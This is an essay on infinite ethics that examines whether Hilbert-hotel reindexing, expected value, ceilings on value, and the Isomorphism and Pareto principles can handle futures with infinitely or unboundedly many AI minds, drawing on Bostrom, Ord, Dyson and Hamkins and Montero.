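# Can reindexing infinite populations rescue expected-value reasoning about futures with unboundedly many AI minds?

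## Infinite totals, expected value and Hilbert's hotel

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about outcomes with infinitely many individuals. In a finite population, we can add up how well everyone's life goes and compare the totals. With infinitely many lives, the total is often infinite or undefined, and the comparison fails. Writers on the subject usually have immortal people or an infinite cosmos in mind.

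The problem also arises with artificial intelligence. A digital mind would be a running program, and many copies of a program can run at once, so a future in which AI systems keep creating minds has no obvious limit on its population. Anyone who weighs such futures by expected value needs to know what to do when the number of minds is infinite or has no upper limit. One suggested repair borrows from Hilbert's hotel, an imaginary full hotel with infinitely many rooms that can always take another guest. It would shift or rearrange the individuals, then compare outcomes by how the individuals match up.

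### Expected value with finite and infinite stakes

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard rule, as the philosopher Bostrom states it in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), is to choose the act with the highest expected value.

Suppose a laboratory can build one of two systems, and that every mind either system creates would have a life worth one unit of value. The safe system creates 100 minds for certain. The risky one has a one-in-ten chance of creating 2,000 minds and otherwise creates none. The safe system has an expected value of 1 × 100 = 100, and the risky one has an expected value of 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 200, so the rule favors the risky one. If its chance of success were one in a hundred, its expected value would be only 20, and at one in twenty the two systems would be equal. People want expected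 value to provide this kind of exchange rate between size and probability.

Now let the risky system, if it works, create infinitely many minds. A one-in-a-million chance of that is worth a millionth of infinity, which is still infinity. To see why, pick any finite number, say a trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of anything above a million trillion has an expected value above a trillion, and an infinite total is above a million trillion. The same reasoning disposes of every other finite number, so no finite number is large enough to be the answer. But the certainty of an infinite total is also worth infinity. The long shot and the sure thing come out level, although nobody offered the two would hesitate. (Hyperreal numbers, which Bostrom also tries, include infinities of many different sizes; the ordinary infinity symbol does not.)

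Finite stakes also make no difference to an infinite expected value. If the long shot came with a 999,999-in-a-million chance of disaster for everyone now alive, its expected value would still be infinite, because infinity minus a large finite loss is infinity. Bad lives cause a further problem, because an outcome with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many equally bad ones has a total of infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value. Since infinity plus five is infinity, the difference could equally be five or zero.

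Bostrom argues that cosmology gives us reason to take infinite populations seriously. He calls a world canonically infinite when it contains infinitely many good things, each worth at least some fixed amount, and infinitely many bad things, each at least that bad. (The fixed amount matters because goods worth a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to only one.) He thinks the evidence suggests that the actual world is probably like this. Even if the probability were modest, every act open to a human being would have the same infinite expectation of good and the same infinite expectation of bad, so the expected-value rule would give no reason to prefer one act to another.

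Pascal's wager has a similar structure. It holds that any chance of eternity in heaven outweighs every earthly sacrifice, and a person can reject it by saying that she does not want heaven infinitely much. Bostrom points out that this reply is not available to anyone who thinks the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts. If infinitely many lives are each worth at least one unit, the sum is infinite regardless of what anybody wants.

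Nor would it be enough to find some way of ranking infinite outcomes from best to worst. Bostrom gives an example with three worlds, written here as the value at each successive place in them:

- best: 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, …
- middle: 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, 7, 8, 13, …
- worst: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

The best world is three units better than the middle one at two of every three places, and one unit worse at the remaining place. Suppose one act leads to the middle world for certain, while another leads to the best world with probability *p* and to the worst world otherwise. If the best, middle and worst worlds had values of 10, 6 and 2, the gamble would be as good as the certainty when *p* was one half. A ranking alone isn't enough to determine this probability, because it leaves out how much better one world is than another.

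John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover such amounts from a person's preferences among gambles. But as Bostrom notes, their method starts from a ranking of gambles, which is missing here. A repair therefore has to compare infinite outcomes in a way that still works once probabilities are included.

### The assumption about AI minds

Bostrom's infinite populations come from cosmology, but his argument extends to AI minds with little change because the arithmetic depends only on how many lives there are and what each is worth. The extension assumes that AI minds have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them.

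People disagree about whether any AI system has welfare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described itself as "deeply uncertain" about such questions in *Exploring model welfare* (2025), and Fortune (2026) quotes a similar statement about Claude's own well-being from the company's January 2026 constitution for Claude. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects this uncertainty, writing in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer".

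This dispute affects the expected-value calculation less than one might expect. Suppose a reader thinks Suleyman is almost certainly right and puts the chance of AI welfare at one in a million. If infinitely many AI minds are a real possibility, that reader still faces a tiny chance of infinite value, which the ordinary rule counts as infinite expected value. This could be a reason to worry about AI welfare, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust the rule.

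### The hotel

The mathematician David Hilbert told the hotel story in a lecture course at Göttingen in the winter of 1924–25 to illustrate the difference between finite and infinite collections. He attached little importance to it and left it out of his well-known address on the infinite the following June. The lectures were not published until 2013. The physicist George Gamow made the hotel better known by retelling the story in a 1947 book for general readers. The historian of science Kragh at first credited Gamow with inventing it, then retracted the claim and set out this history in *The True (?) Story of Hilbert's Infinite Hotel* (2014).

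The hotel has infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every room has a guest. When a traveler arrives, the manager asks the guest in each room *n* to move to room *n* + 1. There is no last room, so every guest has a room to move to, and room 1 is free for the traveler. The same method works for any finite number of newcomers.

If infinitely many travelers arrive together, moving each guest up by a fixed number of rooms does not free enough rooms. The manager instead sends the guest in room *n* to room 2*n*. The old guests now fill the even-numbered rooms. The newcomers take the odd ones, with the first in room 1, the second in room 3, and the third in room 5, so everyone has their own room.

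Both moves rely on one-to-one matching, which pairs each member of one collection with exactly one member of another and leaves no member of either unpaired. Mathematicians count two collections as the same size when such a matching exists. There are therefore as many even numbers as whole numbers, since *n* pairs with 2*n*. A collection is countably infinite when its members match one-to-one with 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the hotel's rooms do. Hilbert's companion example was an infinite dance at which every lady has a partner, and the organizer can still find a partner for a lady who comes late. In a finite collection a part is always smaller than the whole, so an ordinary full hotel has to turn people away.

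Hilbert held that the infinite was "nowhere to be found in reality" and served only as an idea. Infinite ethics begins by taking seriously the possibility that the physical world is infinite.

A permutation is a stricter kind of rearrangement that sends every individual to exactly one individual's place and leaves no place empty. Hilbert's moves are not permutations of the original guests among the original rooms, because they leave some rooms empty. If the corridor ran endlessly in both directions, with rooms numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, moving everyone up by one would be a permutation, because the guest from the room below would fill each vacated room.

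Bostrom has a version of the hotel in which nobody arrives and the guests only trade rooms. Each guest has a welfare of either one or zero. At the start the pattern along the corridor is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so that every third room holds a happy guest. The manager wants the pattern 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, with happy guests in two rooms out of three. The following moves produce it:

| Old room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
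|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's welfare | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New room | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 18 |

The happy guests move, in order, into the rooms whose numbers are not multiples of three, and the unhappy guests take the multiples of three. Every room ends up with one guest, and no guest is happier or sadder than before, but someone walking down the corridor now finds twice the proportion of happy guests. In a hotel with three rooms and one happy guest, swapping rooms would leave the proportion at one in three.

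### Three uses of reindexing

"Hilbert-style reindexing" describes moves like these and is not an established name for a theory. The phrase can refer to three different proposals. The first uses reindexing as a test of equal value: two outcomes are equally good if some relabeling turns one into the other. The second treats reindexing as a symmetry that comparisons must respect, so anyone who ranks one outcome above another must keep that ranking when both are relabeled in the same way. In the third, reindexing means choosing an order in which to add up infinitely many individuals' welfare, such as starting at room 1 and working upward.

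The two methods give different answers for Bostrom's hotel. If reindexing is used as a test of equal value, the two patterns are equally good, because swapping rooms turns one into the other. If value is added up in room order, the cheerful pattern is better, because after the first 3*n* rooms its running total is 2*n* and the gloomy pattern's is *n*, so the gap keeps growing.

Bostrom attributes a principle with this verdict to the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, and he notes a drawback, which is that a world can improve without anyone in it becoming better off. The symmetry requirement only links a verdict about this pair to verdicts about other pairs with the same structure, so it does not by itself decide between the two patterns. An argument that begins with reindexing in one of these senses and ends with it in another therefore equivocates, even if each step resembles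 moving guests between rooms in Hilbert's hotel.

### Infinite and unbounded

All of the hotel's tricks require infinitely many guests at once. Here, "unbounded" describes a population that has no upper limit but is never infinite.

Suppose an AI system creates one mind and then flips a fair coin. On heads it creates another mind and flips again, and on tails it stops. The chance of ending with exactly one mind is a half, with two minds a quarter, and with three an eighth. Ignoring an endless run of heads, which has probability zero, every possible outcome contains a finite number of minds. But there is no upper limit on that number, because any finite number has some chance of being exceeded.

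The expected number of minds in this example is two, so an unbounded population does not by itself make expected value unusable. Problems arise only when the numbers at stake grow fast enough to offset their shrinking probabilities.

Each outcome of the coin-flipping system contains finitely many minds, like an ordinary hotel that has no room for more guests once it is full. Its total welfare is a finite sum, so rearranging the minds within an outcome cannot create or remove a difference in value. If expected value fails for an unbounded population, the cause is the infinite number of possible outcomes.

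## AI minds without an upper limit: finite in every outcome or infinite in some

There might one day be infinitely many AI minds, or a finite number that nobody can put an upper limit on. Whether the infinite case is possible depends partly on physics. The finite case requires only uncertainty about the future, so it is harder to dismiss.

### Copying and the size of the universe

AI minds could become enormously numerous because software can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with spare hardware can reproduce software quickly and exactly, and that manufacturers can keep adding hardware for as long as its earnings cover its cost. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. They expect the number of digital minds to grow exponentially or faster "until limited by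 other constraints". If a single mind doubled every year, there would be more than 10³⁰ after a century.

Replacement raises the count further, because an operator who deletes a mind can immediately put a copy of the newest version in its place. A fixed stock of machines could therefore host a long succession of short lives. Shulman and Bostrom also think that digital minds could run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than human ones. The total depends partly on whether exact copies count as separate minds. However they are counted, though, finite hardware running for a finite time hosts a finite number of minds, so an infinite number would require endless space or endless time.

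The philosopher Ord notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) that some mainstream cosmological theories suggest space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets. If some fixed share of those planets produce AI, there are already infinitely many AI minds. The philosopher Meacham points out in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that many physical theories also give a tiny chance, in each period, that a sentient individual will form by accident in any reasonably sized region of space. Over an infinite time, this would happen infinitely often. Nobody would have built these individuals, so they would not be AI minds, but they would belong to the same infinite total.

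People on Earth can affect almost none of these distant minds, but the ordinary rule still counts them, and they make the total infinite whatever anyone does.

### Dyson's endless future

Endless time is different because the minds in it could descend from systems that people build now. The obvious obstacle is energy, since a galaxy holds a finite supply and minds that draw on it at a constant rate will exhaust it. *Time without end* (Dyson, 1979) proposes a way for a society to live forever on a finite supply of energy.

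He assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure, not its material. Anyone who thinks a computer program could have welfare already assumes something similar. He then supposed that if we copied a creature with all its energies scaled down by some factor, and cooled its surroundings by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences, slowed by that factor. At half the temperature, a second's worth of experience takes two seconds. The copy uses a quarter of the power, so each moment of experience takes half as much energy. A society that keeps cooling therefore gets more and more experience out of each unit of energy.

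Cooling alone fails because of waste heat. The heat a society produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate into space falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. The society therefore can't cool any further or reduce its power use below a minimum, and its finite store of energy runs out.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society thinks for a while, then shuts down while its radiators keep working. As the universe ages, the society reduces the share of time it spends awake in proportion to its temperature. Its average heat output then also falls with the cube of the temperature, so the radiators can keep up.

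In Dyson's worked example, both the temperature and the share of time awake fall as *t* to the power −3/8, where *t* is the age of the universe. The rate of experience is proportional to the product of the two, so it falls as *t* to the power −3/4. Power use has one more factor of temperature, so it falls as *t* to the power −9/8. A quantity that falls as a power of *t* adds up to a finite total over all time if it falls faster than 1/*t*, and to infinity otherwise. The society therefore has an infinite amount of experience on a finite amount of energy. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

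The total amount of experience would grow without limit, but only as the fourth root of time, so the universe would have to become sixteen times older for the total to double. The experience might belong to a single immortal mind or to an endless succession of minds. If equal amounts of experience are worth about the same, total welfare is infinite in either case. Ord describes a version in which the total grows only logarithmically, and counts it as infinitely valuable but far worse than a future of constant flourishing.

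### What cosmologists have found since

When Dyson wrote, physicists assumed that gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. The usual explanation is dark energy, a property of empty space that pushes galaxies apart. In its simplest form, the cosmological constant, its density never changes.

The scheme would fail in a universe with a cosmological constant. Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that faint radiation with a fixed temperature would fill such a universe, and that no society could stay colder than this radiation without spending energy on refrigeration. The energy needed for each moment of experience would therefore stop falling, and a finite store of energy would sustain only finitely many moments. The society could not collect more energy, because the expansion would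 carry everything outside its neighborhood out of reach.

Krauss and Starkman went further and argued that hibernation fails in any universe that expands forever. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to fix it. A society with a finite amount of matter also has a finite memory, which it must keep erasing to make room for new thoughts, and erasing produces heat. They concluded that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations, although creatures with metabolisms like ours could in principle last for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

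Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, reopened the question by considering dark energy that thins out over time. In the simplest such models, the background temperature falls as 1/*t*, which is faster than Dyson's society needs to cool. In reply to the claim about finite systems, they suggested that an expanding horizon keeps making new, lower-energy states available, though they called this argument speculative. They agreed that memory stays finite for as long as the expansion accelerates, so life might go on forever, but "any individual is doomed to mortality".

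Dyson partly conceded in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), writing that Krauss and Starkman are right if life is digital and that he is right if it is analog. A digital device stores information in separate states with a fixed energy gap between them, and it can no longer change state once the temperature is far below what that gap requires. Dyson said he would choose a cloud of dust grains, which spreads out as it cools and has no such gap.

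This is especially a problem for an endless future of AI minds, because they would run on digital hardware. Freese and Kinney's reply might solve it, but it is hard to see how a memory chip of fixed size would use the new states. Even if the machines ran forever, a finite memory can hold only a finite number of different thoughts, so the minds would eventually repeat old ones.

Recent observations have not settled whether dark energy is constant. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports on the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Its first three years of data suggest that dark energy is weakening. The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. A catalog of almost 3,000 exploding stars, described in *Scientists study 3,000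 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026), also points toward change. However, *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (Space Daily, 2026) mentions another result from this year that moved part of the evidence back toward a constant.

Confirming that dark energy is weakening would not be enough for Dyson's purposes. If it weakens enough for gravity to take over, the universe could collapse, and Dyson found that no way of speeding up life would allow infinite experience in a collapsing universe.

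Infinitely many AI minds from an endless future therefore look unlikely, but even a tiny chance of them keeps the expected value infinite.

### A gamble with only finite outcomes

Suppose, then, that we are certain every possible future is finite. Expected value can still be infinite.

Suppose an AI system starts with two happy minds and flips a fair coin. It stops on tails, but on heads it doubles the number of minds and flips again. It ends up with 2ⁿ minds with probability 1/2ⁿ, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each mind's life is worth one unit.

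| Number of minds | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Contribution to expected value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The expected population is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, although every outcome contains a finite number of minds. This is a population version of the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. The earlier coin-flipping system, which added one mind for each head, had an expected population of only two. Doubling makes the expectation infinite because the population grows exactly as fast as the probabilities fall.

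The infinite expectation is a poor guide to what will happen. The system has 511 chances in 512 of stopping at 512 minds or fewer. If it had to stop doubling at 2²⁶⁵ minds, a little under the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, the expected number of minds would be 266 instead of infinite. The rest of the infinite expectation comes from populations larger than 2²⁶⁵.

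Ord explains why it is also hard to say what the gamble is worth. Any finite value is too low, because a version of the gamble that stops after enough flips has a higher expected value, and the full gamble is better still. But an infinite value seems too high, since the result is certain to be finite. Suppose the system draws its number before it creates anybody, and the number is a billion. Under the rule, the operators should discard that number and draw again, and they would know before the first draw that they should do this whatever number came up.

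### An uncertain risk of extinction

Nobody is likely to build a system that doubles on coin flips, but Ord notes that ordinary uncertainty about extinction can produce the same result.

If a civilization faces the same risk *r* of extinction every year, it can expect to last about 1/*r* years. A risk of 1% gives 100 years and a risk of 0.1% gives 1,000. Now suppose nobody knows the rate, and we spread our probability evenly over all rates from 0 to some maximum *K*. The expected duration is the average of 1/*r* over that range:

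(1/*K*) × ∫₀ᴷ (1/*r*) d*r* = ∞

If *K* is 1%, the rate has a one-half chance of being between 0.5% and 1%, where the civilization can expect to last at least 100 years, so this part of the range adds at least 50 years to the average. The rate has a one-quarter chance of being between 0.25% and 0.5%, where the civilization can expect to last at least 200 years, which adds at least another 50. Each further step toward zero halves the probability and doubles the minimum expected duration, so it also adds at least 50 years. There are infinitely many steps, so the average is infinite.

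The civilization in this example ends with probability one, because an extinction rate of exactly zero has probability zero and every other rate leads to extinction eventually. Its chance of lasting a million years is about one in 10,000. Yet if it creates AI minds at a steady pace for as long as it survives, the expected number of AI minds is infinite.

The calculation depends entirely on rates very close to zero. If we knew that the risk was at least one in a billion a year, the expected duration would be about 1,600 years. If everything had to stop after 10⁵⁰ years, it would be about 11,000 years. If our probability density were proportional to the rate instead of uniform, it would be 200 years. No observation we could make would tell us which of these treatments of tiny risks is correct, but someone who wants to use expected value has to choose one.

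### Rearranging the states

Reindexing the minds doesn't help with either gamble, because every outcome has a finite total. Only rearranging the states, the different ways the uncertainty could turn out, could help. Meacham treats infinitely many states and infinitely many contributions to welfare as separate sources of trouble.

Sometimes the order of the states matters. Meacham gives the example of a bet on coin flips whose possible results contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to its expected value. Added in that order, they come to about 0.69. If we instead take two losses after every gain, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 and so on, the same terms come to half as much. With AI minds, the losses would be outcomes full of miserable lives. So we would need a reason to prefer one order of states before we could use expected value. Choosing an order would not help with the doubling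 system, because its contributions are all positive and add up to infinity in every order.

A more promising idea is to match states between gambles, treating two gambles as equally good if they give the same chances of the same numbers of minds. This seems hard to object to. If two AI systems each have a half chance of creating two minds, a quarter chance of creating four, and so on, it doesn't seem to matter which coin flips lead to which result.

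To test the idea, let *Z* be the number of minds that the doubling system creates, and suppose a laboratory has two sites. The laboratory flips one more fair coin, independent of the others. On heads, the first site creates 2 minds and the second creates 2*Z*. On tails, the first creates 2*Z* and the second creates 2. Call the number of minds created at the first site *X* and the number at the second *Y*.

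Taken by itself, *X* takes each value with the same probability as *Z*. It is 2 when the coin lands heads, which has probability one half. It is 4 when the coin lands tails and *Z* is 2, which has probability one quarter, 8 when the coin lands tails and *Z* is 4, which has probability one eighth, and so on. As in Hilbert's hotel, tails moves every possible value up one place, and heads fills the empty first place. By symmetry, *Y* also has these probabilities.

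Compare this with a simpler plan, on which each site creates *Z* minds:

| Extra coin | *Z* | *X* | *Y* | *X* + *Y* | 2*Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Tails | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Heads | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Tails | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Heads | 8 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Tails | 8 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 16 |

The plan with the extra coin produces two more happy minds in every state, so it is better according to Statewise Dominance, the principle that a gamble certain to turn out better is better. But each site faces the same chances under both plans. If equal chances make gambles equally good, then *X* and *Y* are each as good as *Z*. If the value of a plan is also the sum of the values at its two sites, the plans are equally good, which contradicts Statewise Dominance.

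This could not happen if the expected values were finite. The expected value of *X* is half of 2 plus half of twice the expected value of *Z*, which is one more than the expected value of *Z*. But *X* and *Z* take each value with the same probability, so their expected values must also be equal, which is impossible if they are finite. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who work on the foundations of statistics, have studied conflicts of this kind.

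We have to give up at least one of these principles, and Statewise Dominance is the hardest to give up because the two extra minds are guaranteed. One could deny that values at separate sites add up, but the infinite expectation came from adding them. Someone who wants to keep adding them should stop treating gambles as equally good merely because their states match. So Hilbert's trick fails to prove equal value here, even before we assume that there are infinitely many minds.

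### A ceiling on value, or fanaticism

Ord reports that many decision theorists respond by ruling out unbounded value. On their view, the value of an outcome approaches a ceiling as the outcome improves, however many happy minds it contains. The doubling system then has a finite expected value below that ceiling. The two-site example also stops being paradoxical, because the value of the whole population is no longer the sum of the values at each site.

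An upper limit on value causes problems even for ordinary finite choices. Ord objects that we can no longer hold that creating an additional happy life is equally valuable however many others there will be. Suppose the value of *N* happy minds is *N*/(*N* + 1 billion), which approaches one as *N* grows. Adding a thousand happy minds to a population of a trillion is then worth about a millionth as much as creating them in an empty world, even if the two groups never meet and the lives are just as good.

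A ceiling also makes people strangely cautious. On the same formula, a trillion minds are worth about 0.999, and no population is worth more than one. A guaranteed trillion minds is therefore better than a 99.8% chance of any larger number and a 0.2% chance of none. The ceiling doesn't help much with infinite populations either. If every infinite population of happy minds has the maximum value, making all of them happier adds no value.

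Those who reject ceilings face the charge of fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize is worth pursuing however small the chance of getting it. Suppose a laboratory can either create a billion happy minds for certain or take a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of creating 10⁴⁰. The gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁰ happy minds, ten times as much as the certain option, but a laboratory that takes it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If the prize is infinite, any chance of getting it, however small, beats every finite good.

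Ord wants to keep value unbounded, and he gives gambles like the doubling system infinite values of different sizes. He accepts that his theory is fanatical, but he points out that fanaticism already arises with large finite prizes, so he doubts that changing how we handle infinity would solve it. His best guess is that there are limits to what morality can demand, and that we are sometimes allowed to choose an option that is not the best.

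That might satisfy a person asked to give up everything for a long shot, but it is less convincing when a laboratory wants to take the long shot. On Ord's view, the laboratory is allowed to decline the gamble even though gambling is the better option. Most people who object to fanaticism think the gamble is the worse option.

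## Reindexing as proof that two populations are equally good

The boldest use of reindexing is to treat a matching as proof of equal value. On this view, two outcomes are equally good if we can pair all the individuals in one with all the individuals in the other, one-to-one, so that both members of each pair have the same welfare.

This principle is called Isomorphism. *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (Hamkins and Montero, 2000) defends it against philosophers who held that an infinite outcome must be better if everyone in it is better off.

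### The pattern of welfare

AI minds, like people, seem to have no natural order, so under Isomorphism two outcomes match if they contain the same number of minds at every level of welfare, with all countable infinities treated as the same number. Moments in time do have a natural order, so a matching between moments would also have to keep them in the same sequence and the same distance apart.

Most people who add up welfare already accept Isomorphism for finite populations. If one mind has a welfare of 3 and another has 5, swapping them leaves the total at 8, and anyone who preferred one arrangement would be favoring a particular mind. Hamkins and Montero extended this reasoning to infinite populations. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), their main critics, summarize the argument in *Infinite Utilitarianism* as the claim that the pattern of value matters, but not its specific locations.

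Hamkins and Montero imagine a soccer team with infinitely many players, all on the field at once. For every integer *k*, player *k* has a talent of *k*. A trainer offers to raise everyone's talent by one.

| Player | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent before training | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Talent after training | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Hamkins and Montero think the coach would achieve nothing by hiring the trainer. Player 1 ends up with player 2's old talent of 2, player 2 ends up with player 3's, and so on. Both before and after the training, exactly one player has each whole number as their talent. The matching moves everyone along by one, so it also preserves the order of the players and the distances between them.

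They accept that an outcome is at least as good as another if everyone has at least as much in it, and deny only that such gains must make it better. In *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* (2000), Hamkins and Montero write of another infinite case that extra money does not make you poorer, but "neither in this case does it make you any richer".

The online essay *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements* points out that relabeling also restores the original pattern if everybody loses one unit. The coach therefore has no reason to pay for the training or to worry about an illness that takes one unit of talent from every player.

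### Players and positions

The example is appealing partly because it is ambiguous about where the talent is. Lauwers and Vallentyne ask us to imagine that each player gains one unit and then takes the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Player 3, who now has a talent of 4, moves to position 4. Every position then has the same talent as before, and Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that the team is no better. But if the players stay where they are, every position has a more talented player than before. Lauwers and Vallentyne think this team has improved, so here they disagree with Hamkins and Montero.

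Before applying a principle about gains, we have to decide what the basic locations of value are. Lauwers and Vallentyne choose positions for a soccer team, but they think people are the most natural choice in ethics. This seems right. We can ignore which player fills which position because the players are there to win games, but a person's happiness matters to that person whatever position they occupy.

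If AI minds are the locations of value, the servers that run them are like positions. Suppose every mind gains one unit of welfare and then moves to the server of the mind that used to be one unit better off. Each server would then run a mind with the same welfare as the one it ran before, but every mind would be better off. In a comment below *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements*, a reader similarly objects that infinitely many conscious beings would each tell you that their lives had improved, and that relabeling them changes nothing outside your own mind.

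There is something to be said for positions, though. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, discusses a thought experiment of Amanda Askell's about a freezer that contains infinitely many embryos. Once defrosted, each becomes a person who lives for eighty years on an island with room for one. Suppose that conditions on the island alternate forever between poor, with a welfare of 1, and good, with a welfare of 2. If we defrost the embryos in numerical order, the odd-numbered ones get poor lives and the even-numbered ones get good lives. Now consider a different order:

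| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Original order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| New order | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Embryo 1 now gets a good life, and everyone else has the same welfare as before. If people are the locations of value, the new order is better, since one person gains and nobody loses. Jonsson replies that the order plausibly shouldn't matter, because conditions on the island are exactly the same. He proposes comparing whoever is born at each time in one outcome with whoever is born at that time in the other.

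Jonsson does not discuss AI, but a library of saved minds waiting for their turn on a server would work like the freezer. If rearranging the queue seems pointless, that is some evidence for Hamkins and Montero's claim that the pattern is what matters, but it isn't enough to establish Isomorphism. Jonsson himself thinks an island with good conditions in every second period is better than one with good conditions in every fourth, even though the two have the same number of good periods and the same number of poor ones.

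### Twice as many happy minds

A similar pair of futures shows the conflict with Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if some individuals are better off and none are worse off. Suppose the same AI minds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, exist in both futures. In the sparse future, every fourth mind has a welfare of 1 and the others have 0. In the dense future, every second mind has 1 and the others have 0.

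| Mind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in the sparse future | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Welfare in the dense future | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partner in the dense future | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 4 |

Minds 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in the dense future, and no mind is worse off, so Pareto implies that the dense future is better. But the last row of the table pairs each mind in the sparse future with a mind in the dense future that has the same welfare. The sparse future's happy minds 4, 8, 12 and so on pair with the dense future's happy minds 2, 4, 6 and so on, and its unhappy minds pair, in order, with the dense future's odd-numbered minds. No mind is left over in either future, so under Isomorphism the two futures are equally good.

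Mind 2 is paired with mind 3 in the dense future, which has a welfare of 0, so the pairing shows no change. Mind 2's own welfare rises from 0 to 1, but the pairing never compares mind 2 with itself. In Bostrom's version of the hotel, a similar matching followed each guest to a new room, and nobody's welfare changed. Here the matching connects different minds, so it hides gains such as mind 2's.

Ord cites a 1998 result by Lauwers showing that no ranking can satisfy Pareto and also treat every infinite permutation as making no difference. Permutations of finitely many individuals cause no such conflict. Another option is to require only Permutation Invariance, under which a comparison must stay the same when we reindex both outcomes in the same way. Askell's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018) combines a requirement of this kind with Pareto.

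Isomorphism has an even stranger consequence if it applies to populations with different members. Suppose a laboratory plans to create infinitely many AI minds, each with a welfare of 1, and then cancels every second one. It still creates infinitely many minds with a welfare of 1, so Isomorphism implies that the reduced plan is just as good. Lauwers and Vallentyne find such verdicts implausible for anyone who adds up welfare, because the larger population has all the value of the smaller one "plus much more".

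### From one better player to a better team

Hamkins and Montero could reply that these examples beg the question, since they have already rejected Pareto. Lauwers and Vallentyne therefore try to derive Pareto from principles that Hamkins and Montero accept, plus one more. The argument uses three principles:

- **Sum:** if the welfare in each of two outcomes adds up to a finite total, the outcome with the higher total is better, and equal totals are equally good. Where individuals have no natural order, the total must be the same in whatever order we add.
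- **Loose Pareto:** if two outcomes contain the same individuals, and each has at least as much welfare in one as in the other, then that outcome is at least as good.
- **Zero Independence:** if we add the same amount to an individual's welfare in both outcomes, and do this for every individual, the ranking of the two outcomes does not change. The amount can differ from one individual to another.

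Hamkins and Montero accept Sum and Loose Pareto. The argument begins with team B, an infinite team of beginners who all have talent 0. A trainer raises the talent at one position to 1, producing team B′, and then does the same at every other position, producing team B″.

| Team | Talent at the first position trained | Talent at every other position |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 |
| B′ | 1 | 0 |
| B″ | 1 | 1 |

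Team B has a total of 0 and B′ has a total of 1, so B′ is better than B by Sum. B″ has an infinite total, so Sum does not apply to it, but it has at least as much talent as B′ at every position. B″ is therefore at least as good as B′ by Loose Pareto, and so better than B.

This does not yet conflict with Isomorphism, because a team of ones does not match a team of zeros. The conflict comes from Zero Independence. Hamkins and Montero's original team has a talent of *k* at position *k*. Adding those talents to the zeros of B gives the team before training, and adding them to the ones of B″ gives the team after training. Since B″ is better than B, Zero Independence implies that the trained team is better than the untrained one. Isomorphism implies that they are equally good, so anyone who accepts all three principles has to reject Isomorphism.

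We can use the same steps on AI minds. We start with every mind at 0 and raise mind 2 to 1, which is an improvement by Sum. Raising minds 6, 10, 14 and so on to 1 as well cannot make things worse, by Loose Pareto. We then add each mind's welfare in the sparse future to both the starting point and the result. This turns the starting point into the sparse future and the result into the dense future, so the dense future is better.

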